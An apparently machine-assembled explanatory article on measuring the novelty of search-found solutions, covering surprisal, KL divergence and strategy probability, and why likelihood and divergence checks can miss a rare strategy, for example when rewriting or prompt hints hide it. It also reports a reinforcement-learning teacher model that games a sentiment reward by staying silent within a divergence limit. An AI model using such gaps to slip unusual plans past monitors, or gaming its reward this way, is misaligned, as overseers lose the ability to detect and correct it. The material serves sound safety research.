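# Token-space and strategy-space measures of how novel a found solution is

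## Text, strategy and outcome: three ways a solution can be new

A search that starts from a language model can draw many candidate answers, score them and keep the best one, or it can train the model until high-scoring answers become common. The resulting text, computer program or plan is called a *found solution*. Novelty measures quantify how far a found solution departs from what the model would ordinarily have produced. Many compare wording, while others compare the method of solving the problem or what happens when someone carries the solution out. The results can differ widely for the same solution, since a plan can use familiar sentences to describe a method that the model would almost never propose.

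### Probability, surprisal and divergence

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by assigning a probability to every candidate. The model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, while one German example in the textbook has 12 words and 27 tokens. The textbook defines a *base model* as one that has finished only the first stage of training, predicting the next token across billions of words of text. Studies of search need a looser sense, in which the base model is whatever language model the search or training process starts from, even if it is a chat model that has already had plenty of further training.

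The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Because no factor exceeds 1, the probability shrinks as a text gets longer, even if the text is ordinary.

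*Surprisal* is minus the logarithm of a probability. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2, and in nats, each about 1.44 bits, if it is natural. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. When probabilities multiply, their surprisals add, so the surprisal of "all the" is 1.18 + 0.38, or 1.56 bits.

*Perplexity* removes the effect of length. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, and a low value means that the text is predictable under the model. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a toy language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green", and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on this text, which corresponds to three equally likely options at every step. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has a perplexity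 of 1.89. Because surprisal is averaged over all tokens, a single very improbable token in a long text barely changes the perplexity.

*KL divergence* compares two models with each other. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over outputs drawn from P. If P is the red-heavy model and Q the even one, the divergence is 0.66 bits per word. Swapping them gives 0.74, so the order matters. In training, P is usually the trained model and Q the base model. A single found solution has a surprisal under the base model, but it has no KL divergence of its own, because KL divergence is a property of everything a model might produce.

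### One equation, two methods

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 to separate wording from method. One write-up applies the quadratic formula, shows the intermediate line x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2 and simplifies it step by step. Another uses the same method but words it differently, going straight to x = (5 ± 1)/2. A third uses a different method, factoring the left-hand side into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. All three end with x = 2 or x = 3.

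The two formula write-ups therefore differ in *token space*, the space of wordings, but are the same in *strategy space*, the space of ways to solve the problem. Factoring differs from them in both. All three are the same in *outcome space*, which covers what happens when someone carries the solution out, if the outcome means only the pair of roots and not, say, the time taken to find them.

Two phrasings of roughly the same idea can be far apart in token space. In lecture slides, Tsvetkov (2022) gives "spending a lot of money" an illustrative probability of 10⁻⁹ and "disseminating so much currency" one of 10⁻¹⁵, a difference of a factor of a million, or about 20 bits.

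The opposite case matters more for anyone checking a plan. Take two instructions for moving an archive:

- Copy the records to the new server, check the copy, delete the originals.
- Copy the records to the new server, delete the originals, check the copy.

The two plans use the same words and differ only in the order of two clauses. Both read like routine advice, and if the copy succeeds, they end in the same state. If the copy is corrupt, someone following the top plan discovers the fault while the originals are still in place, but someone following the bottom plan discovers it only after destroying them. The size of that difference depends on the server, not the wording, so an outcome-space measure, unlike a token-space measure, needs some description of the environment where the plan will run.

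### When two solutions count as the same

Whether the two archive plans follow different strategies depends on which differences we choose to count. Both follow the same general approach, "copy, then delete", but we could still separate them by their safeguards. A *strategy* is therefore the class of all texts that solve a problem in the same way under a stated rule for "same". Its *strategy probability* is the total probability that the base model gives to that class.

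Researchers use different rules to decide whether two solutions differ. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions to a mathematics problem as different if they diverge meaningfully in the tools they use (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem, or in the viewpoint they take (such as coordinate or synthetic geometry). This rule draws fairly fine distinctions, but it leaves room for opinion. When two people used it to label each of 80 pairs of solutions, they agreed on 80% of the pairs.

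Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, group solutions by the "decisive reasoning move" that gives the argument its structure, and they define new groups for each problem. One problem is to count the towers of 8 cubes a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, with one cube left over. They list two strategies for it. The shorter one uses the fact that every tower of 8 extends to exactly one arrangement of all 9 cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260. The longer one splits the problem by the colour of the leftover cube and adds 280, 420 and 560. The grouping is coarse. They count a solution by generating functions as casework because, they say, it encodes the same cases algebraically. They also count as casework a model's solution that starts from all 3⁸ = 6,561 colourings and subtracts the impossible ones by inclusion–exclusion. Under the rule of Lee and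 colleagues, a generating function could arguably count as a different mathematical tool, and the same set of solutions would then contain more strategies.

Outside mathematics, there may be no method to compare. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) instead counts two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but renamed characters counts as the same story.

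Strategy probability depends on the rule used to group texts into strategies. Merging two strategies adds their probabilities, so a coarser rule can raise a solution's strategy probability but never lower it. Under the finest rule, every text is its own strategy, and strategy probability equals text probability. Under the coarsest, all correct solutions form one strategy, and no correct solution is ever new. A claim that the base model would almost never propose some strategy therefore has no definite meaning without a stated rule.

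### New compared with what

"Novel" also needs a reference point, and the literature uses at least three of them under the same word.

The *base model* is the natural reference for a question about search because the search starts from it. A solution is novel in this sense if the base model assigns a very low probability to it or to its strategy.

*The other samples in a batch* are easier to work with. Hu and colleagues draw 8 solutions to each problem from the model in training and have a larger language model sort them by strategy. They multiply the learning signal from each solution by 1/f^α, where f is the number of solutions in the batch that share its strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 1, if one solution uses factoring and seven use the quadratic formula, the factoring solution keeps its full weight and each of the others keeps a seventh. This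 rewards variety but measures rarity only roughly. A strategy with a probability of 10% will appear exactly once in about 38% of batches of eight, and it then gets the same weight as a one-in-a-million strategy that appears once. The batch also comes from the model at that point in training, so a strategy that is rare late in training may have been common in the base model. Zhang and colleagues likewise count the distinct outputs among ten samples, so ten different clichés would get the highest score and ten copies of a new idea would get the lowest.

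When people call a discovery new, they usually mean new relative to all earlier human work, but nobody has a complete record of that work. Yang and colleagues use a partial substitute, a list of 217 strategies for 80 competition problems, taken from solutions posted on the Art of Problem Solving website. Four language models together produced 50 valid strategies that were not on this list. The site had only one recorded solution for some problems, so a strategy can be missing just because no one posted it.

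Their results also show how much the reference points can differ. The models produced the 50 unlisted strategies when each was asked once per problem for several methods, which suggests that at least some of these strategies were not especially improbable for them. On a subset of 20 problems, the strongest model found only 39 of the 55 strategies on the human list in three runs. The other 16 were familiar to people but, on this evidence, uncommon for the model, so a solution that used one of them would be new relative to the base model but not to the human record.

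### Why measure the distance at all

Every search optimises a score, which is usually an imperfect measure of what its designers want. The score may be accurate on ordinary solutions, since those are the ones people thought about when they wrote it. A strong search looks for the highest score anywhere, so it selects for errors in the score as well as real merit. The more candidates it examines, the more likely it is to settle on an extreme solution that scores well but isn't what the designers wanted.

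Lee and colleagues ran into a mild case of this. Their language-model judge agreed well with people about whether solutions took different approaches, as long as the solutions had not been produced to satisfy it. When they used its judgements as a training reward, the model being trained learned to exploit the judge's particular preferences instead of broadening its range of approaches.

Distance from the base model is an appealing warning sign. The base model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the solutions it often proposes tend to resemble things people have already tried, whose faults they have had a chance to notice. People have less experience with solutions far from these. Likelihood under the base model is also easy to compute, since it takes one pass of the model over the text and needs no human reader or trial run. Training pipelines often compute something close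 to it already, as a penalty on KL divergence that keeps the trained model near its starting point. Hu and colleagues include a small penalty of this kind, with a coefficient of 0.001.

A solution's novelty is an unreliable sign of harm, because a distant solution may be excellent and a familiar one may be harmful. A more basic problem is that the easily computed token-space measure compares wording, while the concern is about strategies and outcomes.

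### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the time, 4–1 in Seoul. After the match, Google reported that the program's move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. That is a surprisal of about 13.3 bits for a single move.

Numbers like this come from a network that predicts human moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the one in an earlier version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui. They trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It gives a probability for every legal move, and on positions held back from training its top choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time. (Google did not name the network behind the figure for move 37, but one of this type is the obvious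 source.)

AlphaGo used these probabilities as a guide and could override them. While looking ahead, it repeatedly followed the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. An improbable move starts with a tiny bonus. If the search does try it and the resulting positions look good, its high estimated value leads the search to try it more often, and the program plays the move it has tried most.

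A Go move can be written in only one way, so its strategy probability equals its text probability. Two of the reference points are also nearly the same, because the network that supplies the starting probabilities is a model of human play. For both reasons, a low likelihood meant that the move was an unusual idea.

The 1 in 10,000 probability given to move 37 doesn't measure how good the move was, since a blunder could have had the same probability. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

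The match between text and strategy also depends on taking one move at a time. A Go plan over many turns can often reach the same position through several orders of play, each with its own probability. Even the first sentence of a plan in English can be worded in countless ways, so the likelihood of the particular wording a search returns can be very different from the likelihood of the strategy.

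## How likely text can carry an unlikely strategy

Written as a formula, the strategy probability of a strategy S is

B(S) = Σ B(y), summed over every text y that expresses strategy S.

Here B is the base model's probability given the task prompt. Checking a found solution's likelihood gives only one term of this sum, the probability of the text that the search returned.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, use a sum of this kind for answers. They split each output into a reasoning trace and a final answer, and define an answer's probability as the total probability of all the outputs that reach it. This grouping is coarse, since solving an equation by factoring and solving it with the quadratic formula would count as one. But their reason for summing also applies to strategies. Two programs can implement the same algorithm with different variable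 names and helper functions, and a score for complete texts scores them separately instead of adding their probabilities. On mathematics and coding benchmarks, sampling that favoured answers with a high total did substantially better than sampling that favoured likely complete texts.

### One text against the sum

Suppose the base model uses a particular strategy to solve a task half the time, in write-ups of about 1,000 tokens that average 1 bit of surprisal per token. The strategy has a surprisal of 1 bit, but each write-up has a surprisal of about 1,000 bits, which is a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹. A rule that flagged any text with a probability below one in a million would flag all of these write-ups.

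Comparing texts of the same length doesn't fix this, because the most likely text can use a strategy that isn't the most likely one. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example in which a toy model writes two letters. The model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "ab" and 0.25 each to "ba" and "bb". (These add up to 0.9, but rescaling them would not change the order.) If we treat the first letter as the strategy and the second as the wording, the most likely text uses strategy "a", but strategy "b" is more likely overall, with a total probability of 0.50 compared with 0.40 for "a".

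A very likely text may also be one that the model would rarely write. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes that the *typical set*, the set of texts we would expect when sampling from a model, often leaves out the single most likely text. In the toy language of "red", "blue" and "green", where "red" has probability 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the most likely 100-word text is "red" 100 times. Its perplexity is only 1.25, compared with about 1.89 for ordinary samples, but the model would produce it about once in five billion tries.

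Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) give a real example in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, had memorised a passage of *Alice in Wonderland* and gave each next token a probability of roughly 99%. They point out that a sample from the model would still probably depart from the passage after about 100 tokens.

A strategy's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, so no text can be more probable than its strategy. A text with a surprisal of 10 bits must therefore express a strategy with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. This bound is useful for a single move or a very short answer. For a 1,000-token plan, it could rule out a one-in-a-million strategy only if the average surprisal were below 0.02 bits per token, and hardly any text is that predictable.

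### A 20-bit decision in a 1,000-token plan

The more worrying error is the opposite one, where a rare strategy appears in text that scores as ordinary. For example, a hypothetical 1,000-token plan that averages 1 bit per token has a perplexity of 2.00. If one decision in the plan adds 20 bits more than the usual choice would, the total rises from 1,000 bits to 1,020 and the average from 1 to 1.02, so the perplexity becomes 2^1.02, or about 2.03.

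Suppose the base model is equally unlikely to make this decision however it words the rest of the plan, and that no other route leads to the same strategy. Summing over all the wordings removes the 1,000 bits that come from the choice of wording and leaves the 20 bits that come from the decision. The strategy therefore has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 1,050,000, while the perplexity has changed by less than 2%.

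The perplexity of ordinary plans varies enough around 2.00 that it would usually hide a shift of that size. If the surprisal of each token has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits and tokens are independent, the total over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √1,000, or about 47 bits. Perplexities from 1.94 to 2.07 are then within one standard deviation of the average. Assuming totals follow a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary plans would catch about 11% of plans with the 20-bit decision. The decision is easier to detect in shorter texts. At 100 tokens, the standard deviation is 15 bits, and a threshold with the same 5% error rate would catch about 38% of such plans.

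The tokens don't have to be independent. Mudireddy and colleagues prove that as a text generated by a language model gets longer, its average surprisal converges to its average *entropy*, where the entropy at a position is the expected surprisal of the model's next token. They also give a formula for the spread, and in their experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, self-generated text stayed within twice the spread given by the formula. For the invented plan, the spread is 0.047 bits per token, and the 20-bit decision moves the average by 0.02 bits, less than half of that. The decision is harder to see in longer plans, because its effect on the average shrinks in proportion to length, while the spread shrinks only with the square root of length.

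### Forking tokens

Averaging over every token seems wasteful if only a few determine the strategy, and there is decent evidence that choices of direction are concentrated in a few tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy at over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. More than half had an entropy near zero. The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "because" and "suppose", which change the direction of an argument or start a new part of it. The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens*.

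They then tested whether these tokens matter in reinforcement learning that rewards the model for correct final answers. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well learning from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy as it did learning from all of them. A 32-billion-parameter model did better with only those tokens, by 11 percentage points on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Learning from only the other 80% worked much worse.

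In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four trained models with their base models, token by token. The trained model's most likely token differed from the base model's at only about 1% to 4% of positions, where the base model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. When they substituted the trained model's token at every such position, the base model reached exactly the trained model's accuracy, which was almost guaranteed because both models always wrote their most likely token. In a more informative test, they substituted tokens only where the base model's entropy was above a fixed threshold, without checking where the models disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair, came close in another and recovered part of the gain in the other two.

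*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports a similar experiment with random sampling, where the result is not guaranteed. Inserting an average of 38 tokens per response from a trained model raised a base model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 25%. Inserting 280 tokens from a more heavily trained model raised it from 8% to over 44%.

These experiments measure whether answers are correct, so they show that a few tokens can redirect a solution, but not that the solution follows a different strategy. They also mostly concern choices between options that were already plausible under the base model, rather than one-in-a-million decisions. In Akgül and colleagues' data, the trained model's preferred token ranked about second on average among the base model's candidates.

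Other work questions what entropy marks. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether models can still answer correctly when part of their written reasoning is removed. Across six models, keeping the sentences with the highest or lowest entropy generally did no better than keeping sentences at random. This is only indirect evidence about forks, because a sentence could settle the strategy and then become redundant once later sentences carry it out. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) finds that the highest-entropy tokens tend to cluster, which makes them poor places to start alternative solutions. Spacing them out raised the pass rate from 12.0 to as much as 15.3, and choosing whole sentences by entropy did even better.

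### Would scoring only the forks help?

Probably not much, and it could remove the only evidence there is.

Tokens with near-zero entropy are almost always the model's top prediction, so their surprisal hardly varies. Dropping them therefore removes little of the 47 bits of noise.

Many of the remaining tokens have nothing to do with strategy. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected phrases that recur across many solutions and guide the argument, such as "let's try a different approach". Most tokens in these planning phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of all high-entropy tokens belonged to such a phrase, and much of the rest was variation in wording. Their definition favours stock phrases over words that name a method, so the true share of high-entropy tokens that concern strategy may be higher. Outside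 mathematics, it may well be lower. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) use entropy to decide which parts of a solution to resample. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, they warn that high entropy in dialogue and open-ended writing often reflects freedom of style.

Suppose all the noise in the 1,000-token plan comes from 200 forking tokens, and 20 of these concern strategy. Scoring just those 20 would cut the standard deviation from 47 bits to about 15, so the 20-bit decision would stand out somewhat. But finding those 20 tokens means reading the plan for its strategy, and at that point it would be simpler to judge the strategy directly.

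An entropy filter can also miss an unlikely choice, because entropy weights each option's surprisal by its probability. An option with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ adds only 20 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00002 bits. Suppose a plan begins "Copy the records to the new server", and the base model is almost certain that the next step is to check the copy. The entropy there is close to zero. If the search writes "delete the originals" instead, the filter would discard the token where the plan makes its most unusual decision. *Sparse but Critical* gives some evidence that this can happen. One of its training methods changed mainly uncertain predictions, but another, with looser limits on how far the model could move, also overrode confident ones.

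A better rule would flag tokens whose surprisal is far above the entropy at their position. If a single token carries all 20 extra bits, it will stand out even in a long plan. The rule fails when the extra bits are spread out, say 2 on each of ten words, and it also flags misspellings and unfamiliar names.

### Conditioning and rewriting

In the cases so far, the 20 bits have been somewhere in the text, but two common features of search can remove them from the score entirely.

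*Conditioning* does this when the prompt already contains the odd idea. The surprisal of an idea and a plan built on it splits into two parts:

surprisal of idea and plan, given the task = surprisal of the idea, given the task + surprisal of the plan, given the task and the idea.

In the invented example, the parts are 20 and 1,000 bits. If the search prompt includes the instruction "try deleting the originals before the check", a score computed under that prompt contains only the 1,000 bits. The plan looks ordinary because the prompt already supplies the unusual strategy.

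The idea can also enter the prompt automatically, because many search programs paste their best earlier candidates into the next prompt and ask for an improvement. Suppose each of five rounds adopts a suggestion that the base model would make 1 time in 16. At 4 bits, no single round looks remarkable, but if all five are needed and no other route leads to the same result, the final strategy has a probability of 1/16⁵, again about one in a million. Scoring the final plan under the original task prompt restores the missing 20 bits, but they are then hard to see among the other 1,000.

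*Rewriting* changes the text but not the strategy. A search might produce a list of actions or a barely readable draft, which the base model then turns into a clear write-up. The model will tend to use wording to which it assigns high probability, whatever the strategy. With a standard deviation of 47 bits between paraphrases, writing two independent versions and keeping the likelier one lowers the surprisal by about 27 bits on average, which is more than enough to cancel 20 bits. This can happen without any intent to hide the strategy, because a preference for fluent text is enough.

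### What total divergence can prove

Likelihood has a much stronger defence if we stop scoring single texts and compare whole distributions. Let R be the distribution of texts that the search returns when run many times on the same task, including any final rewriting step. The KL divergence of R from the base model splits exactly into two parts:

D(R‖B) = divergence between the strategies + average divergence between the wordings of each strategy.

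Neither part can be negative, so the divergence between strategies can't exceed the total. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which holds that sorting outputs into groups can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. If a search always returns a strategy with a base probability of 2⁻²⁰, the strategy part is log₂(1/2⁻²⁰), or 20 bits, so the total is at least 20 bits, whatever the wording.

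This also solves the noise problem. If the search words its plans just as the base model would after choosing the same strategy, then R gives every such plan 2²⁰ times the probability that B does. The log-ratio is 20 bits for each plan, however long or strangely worded, because the surprisal of the wording appears in both probabilities and cancels. The relevant figure is the total for the whole text. Training software that reports an average per token would show 0.02 bits for a 1,000-token plan.

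A low total therefore limits how unlikely a consistently returned strategy can be. If the divergence is 5 bits, any strategy that the search returns every time must have a base probability of at least 1 in 32. We don't need to measure the divergence for the simplest kind of search, which draws n samples from the base model and keeps the best. This search can raise the probability of any strategy by at most a factor of n, and its divergence is at most log₂ n. With 1,000 samples, it will return a one-in-a-million strategy at most once in 1,000 runs on average.

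The bound depends on how reliably the search returns the rare strategy. If it does so half the time, the minimum falls to 9 bits, and if it does so once in 100 runs, to about 0.12 bits. A system run thousands of times could follow the strategy dozens of times while its divergence stayed close to zero. Researchers have also used a theorem and an experiment on a simulated teacher to show that behaviour can become strange at small divergence.

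The calculation also needs the search's own distribution. A model trained by reinforcement learning provides this, because it gives a probability for any text it writes. But for a pipeline that combines several models, a scoring program, repeated selection and a final edit, nobody can compute the probability that it would return a particular plan. A reviewer who has only one plan and the base model can compute only B(y), and so can use only the single-text score. The base model must also be given the original task prompt, because a search that only adds a strange hint to the base model's prompt has zero divergence from the base model given the same hint.

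Finally, a high total doesn't show that the strategy is unusual, because it may come entirely from wording. A change of style that adds 0.1 bits per token adds 100 bits over 1,000 tokens, five times as much as the one-in-a-million strategy. A different author can be enough to raise a single text's score. When Mudireddy and colleagues scored a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by ChatGPT under Llama 3.1 8B, both exceeded the score predicted for Llama's own writing by several times the expected spread. Low scores are inconclusive too, since texts from models trained by reinforcement learning tend to be likely under the base model, as Karan and Du also found.

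### The cost of counting

An alternative is to sample from the base model and count how often the strategy appears. This estimates the strategy's probability directly, without assumptions about wording, but it is slow for rare strategies.

Suppose we draw 16 plans and none uses the strategy. If the strategy has probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 17%. So we can say with 95% confidence only that the probability is below 17%, and the model might still use the strategy in one plan out of ten. For a larger number of samples n, the limit is close to 3/n, so if none of 300 samples uses the strategy, the limit is 1%. Getting the limit below one in a million takes about 3 million samples, or 3 billion tokens for plans of 1,000 tokens. To estimate a one-in-a-million probability rather than just set a limit on it, with a standard error of about a third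 of its value, we would need roughly ten plans that use the strategy, and so about ten million samples.

A person or an automated judge also has to decide which samples use the strategy. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 plans, 3 million samples will produce about 3,000 false hits, compared with around three real ones. People could recheck the flagged plans, but they wouldn't find any real hits that the judge had missed.

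*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of samples needed. It draws from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then reweights each draw to correct for this, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies such methods, and others that work on the model's internal activations, to probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. However, these events are simple. Each occurs when a model's top choice for the next token on a random input is one particular token, which a computer can check instantly.

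The natural way to sample an unlikely strategy more often is to put the odd idea in the prompt. We would sample plans with this hint, keep those that use the strategy, and weight each by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. The average weight, counting plans that don't use the strategy as zero, is an unbiased estimate of B(S). If the hint made the strategy certain and changed nothing else, every weight would be 2⁻²⁰ and a few samples would be enough. In practice a hint also changes the wording, and differences of a fraction of a bit per token add up over a long plan, so one sample can outweigh thousands of others. If the hinted prompt rarely produces the wordings that the base model would normally use for the strategy, most estimates will be too low, making a fairly common strategy look rare.

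## A theorem and an experiment on strange behaviour at small divergence

A small total divergence limits how unlikely a strategy can be under the base model. People who rely on it as a safeguard usually also want the system not to do things that the writers of the training text would never do. But the base model only imitates those writers, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. They prove a theorem about an idealised imitator, then train a language model whose behaviour becomes strange even though its divergence from the base model stays small.

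### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Suppose that in one of every 2⁴⁰ jobs, about one in a trillion, people who move archives delete the originals before checking the copy. An imitator trained on a few thousand jobs has too little data to show that the rate is so low, and might give this action a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand. A search that always deletes first would have a divergence of 10 bits from the imitator but 40 bits from the people.

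Training hardly corrects the imitator's mistake. Learning to predict human text minimises D(people‖imitator), which averages over what people do, so it mainly penalises a model for giving too little probability to those things. The overestimate in this example adds only 0.0014 bits per job to that divergence. Reinforcement learning penalties use the opposite order, D(trained model‖imitator), as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models.

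Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that, in the extreme case, D(trained model‖people) can be infinite even when the trained model and the people are both as close to the imitator as we like. The proof needs only one yes-or-no action that the people never take and that the imitator and the trained model both take with the same tiny probability. The trained model is then identical to the imitator, but it sometimes does something the people never do, so its divergence from them is infinite.

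### The theorem

Proposition 1 shows that the gap is possible, and Theorem 1 identifies situations where it occurs. The imitator in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian predictor. It starts with every program that might predict what the people will do, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that short programs count most. After each action, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted the action well. Its prediction is the weighted average of theirs. This method is called *Solomonoff induction*, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

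The theorem concerns events that have never happened before and that a short program can recognise. Once such an event occurs, there is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores close to the maximum on a given goal and stays close to the imitator. Its total divergence, over all the remaining steps, is at most the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the event, plus some overhead. In symbols,

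D(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d bits.

Here π is the policy, ξ the imitator, U the goal, E the event and h the history so far. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises its argument, v is any target score below the best achievable one, and d is a constant. The third term appears because the search for a policy that scores above v takes the number v·ξ(h) as an input. We can choose v, perhaps slightly lower, to make this number simple.

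The bound doesn't depend on how carefully the people behaved, how long the imitator watched them or how many steps remain.

### Why the bound holds

Suppose an imitator has watched people run archive jobs, and those people always checked the copy before deleting anything. Let E be the first job on a server whose name begins with Z. The proof has five steps.

1. Write a program that searches for a policy scoring above v.
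2. Take any program in the imitator's mixture and build a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts the actions of the high-scoring policy. It is longer than the original by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound.
3. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
4. Until E happens, the twin and the original predict exactly the same things, so no amount of earlier data can change the ratio between their weights.
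5. Every program has a twin, so when E happens the twins hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator must then give any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The log-ratio is at most Δ bits for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

Most of the divergence comes at the start. Each action the policy takes after E is evidence for the twins, so the imitator shifts weight to them, and further actions of the same kind add little divergence. A policy can also behave exactly as the imitator predicts, adding no divergence, until a suitable event occurs, and then use all the divergence it is allowed.

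More training data helps very little, because there are always simple events that have not yet happened. For example, "the billionth job" is a short description of an event that is unprecedented when it happens. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

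The theorem shows that a divergence limit above Δ leaves the high-scoring policy available, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Concluding that the policy is harmful requires a separate premise, that the goal is imperfect and that near-maximal scores on it come from unwanted behaviour such as seizing control of the reward signal. The size of Δ also matters. Cohen and colleagues call d small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but in an ordinary programming language that is probably hundreds or thousands of bits. This is a tight limit when spread over a lifetime of millions of actions. It is also far more than the 14 and 29 bits allowed in their experiment, so the experiment tests the mechanism but not the size of the bound.

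### The silent teacher

In the experiment, Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from late 2023, writes both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning changes only the teacher. A sentiment classifier scores each reply the student finishes from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher receives these scores as rewards until the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

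The researchers first tried a fixed penalty on divergence at each token. Once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, while a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning at all. They then built a hard limit into the policy that capped its total divergence from the original Mixtral in each episode. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to collect much less reward.

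With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student sent empty replies, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. An empty exchange used very few tokens, so many exchanges fit in one episode. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more.

The teacher used much of its divergence budget on the first few responses. Once the transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts another, so the teacher can stay silent with little further divergence. A budget of 10 nats was too small to guarantee silence or to change the spacing, but the teacher still used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

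The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the original Mixtral better than the 20-nat teacher in 89% of pairs, the original better than the 10-nat teacher in 85%, and the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat one in 82%.

### One in 22,000

If a policy always follows some strategy and its divergence from a reference is 10 nats, the reference must give that strategy a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the teacher's policy probably diverges by more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, although it diverges by at most 10 nats from the model of that process.

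Nobody counted such conversations, and the calculation assumes a teacher that is always silent. The 10-nat teacher was less consistent. If only half of its episodes counted as silent, the same reasoning would put it more than 10 nats from the data only if fewer than about one in two billion training conversations were like that. A fully silent teacher would be more than 20 nats away only if the rate were below 1 in 485 million. Web text includes blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so the true rate could be above either threshold. Even if such text brings a silent teacher closer to the data, the teacher is not behaving like the people the model was supposed to imitate.

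The researchers also doubled the episodes to 512 tokens, kept the total budgets the same and trained the agents further. For the larger budget, the average divergence fell from 0.08 to 0.04 nats per token of transcript. Even so, the teacher's share of empty responses stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total divergence, because a per-token average dilutes a one-time switch just as it dilutes a single improbable decision in a long plan.

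The silent transcripts are also likely text under the original Mixtral. If the teacher's choices are nearly deterministic, the total surprisal of its turns under that model is close to its divergence, about 20 nats (29 bits) for the whole episode. A normal teacher averaging 1 bit per token would pass that total after 29 tokens. A check on total likelihood could therefore rate silence as more ordinary than teaching.

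### How far the result reaches

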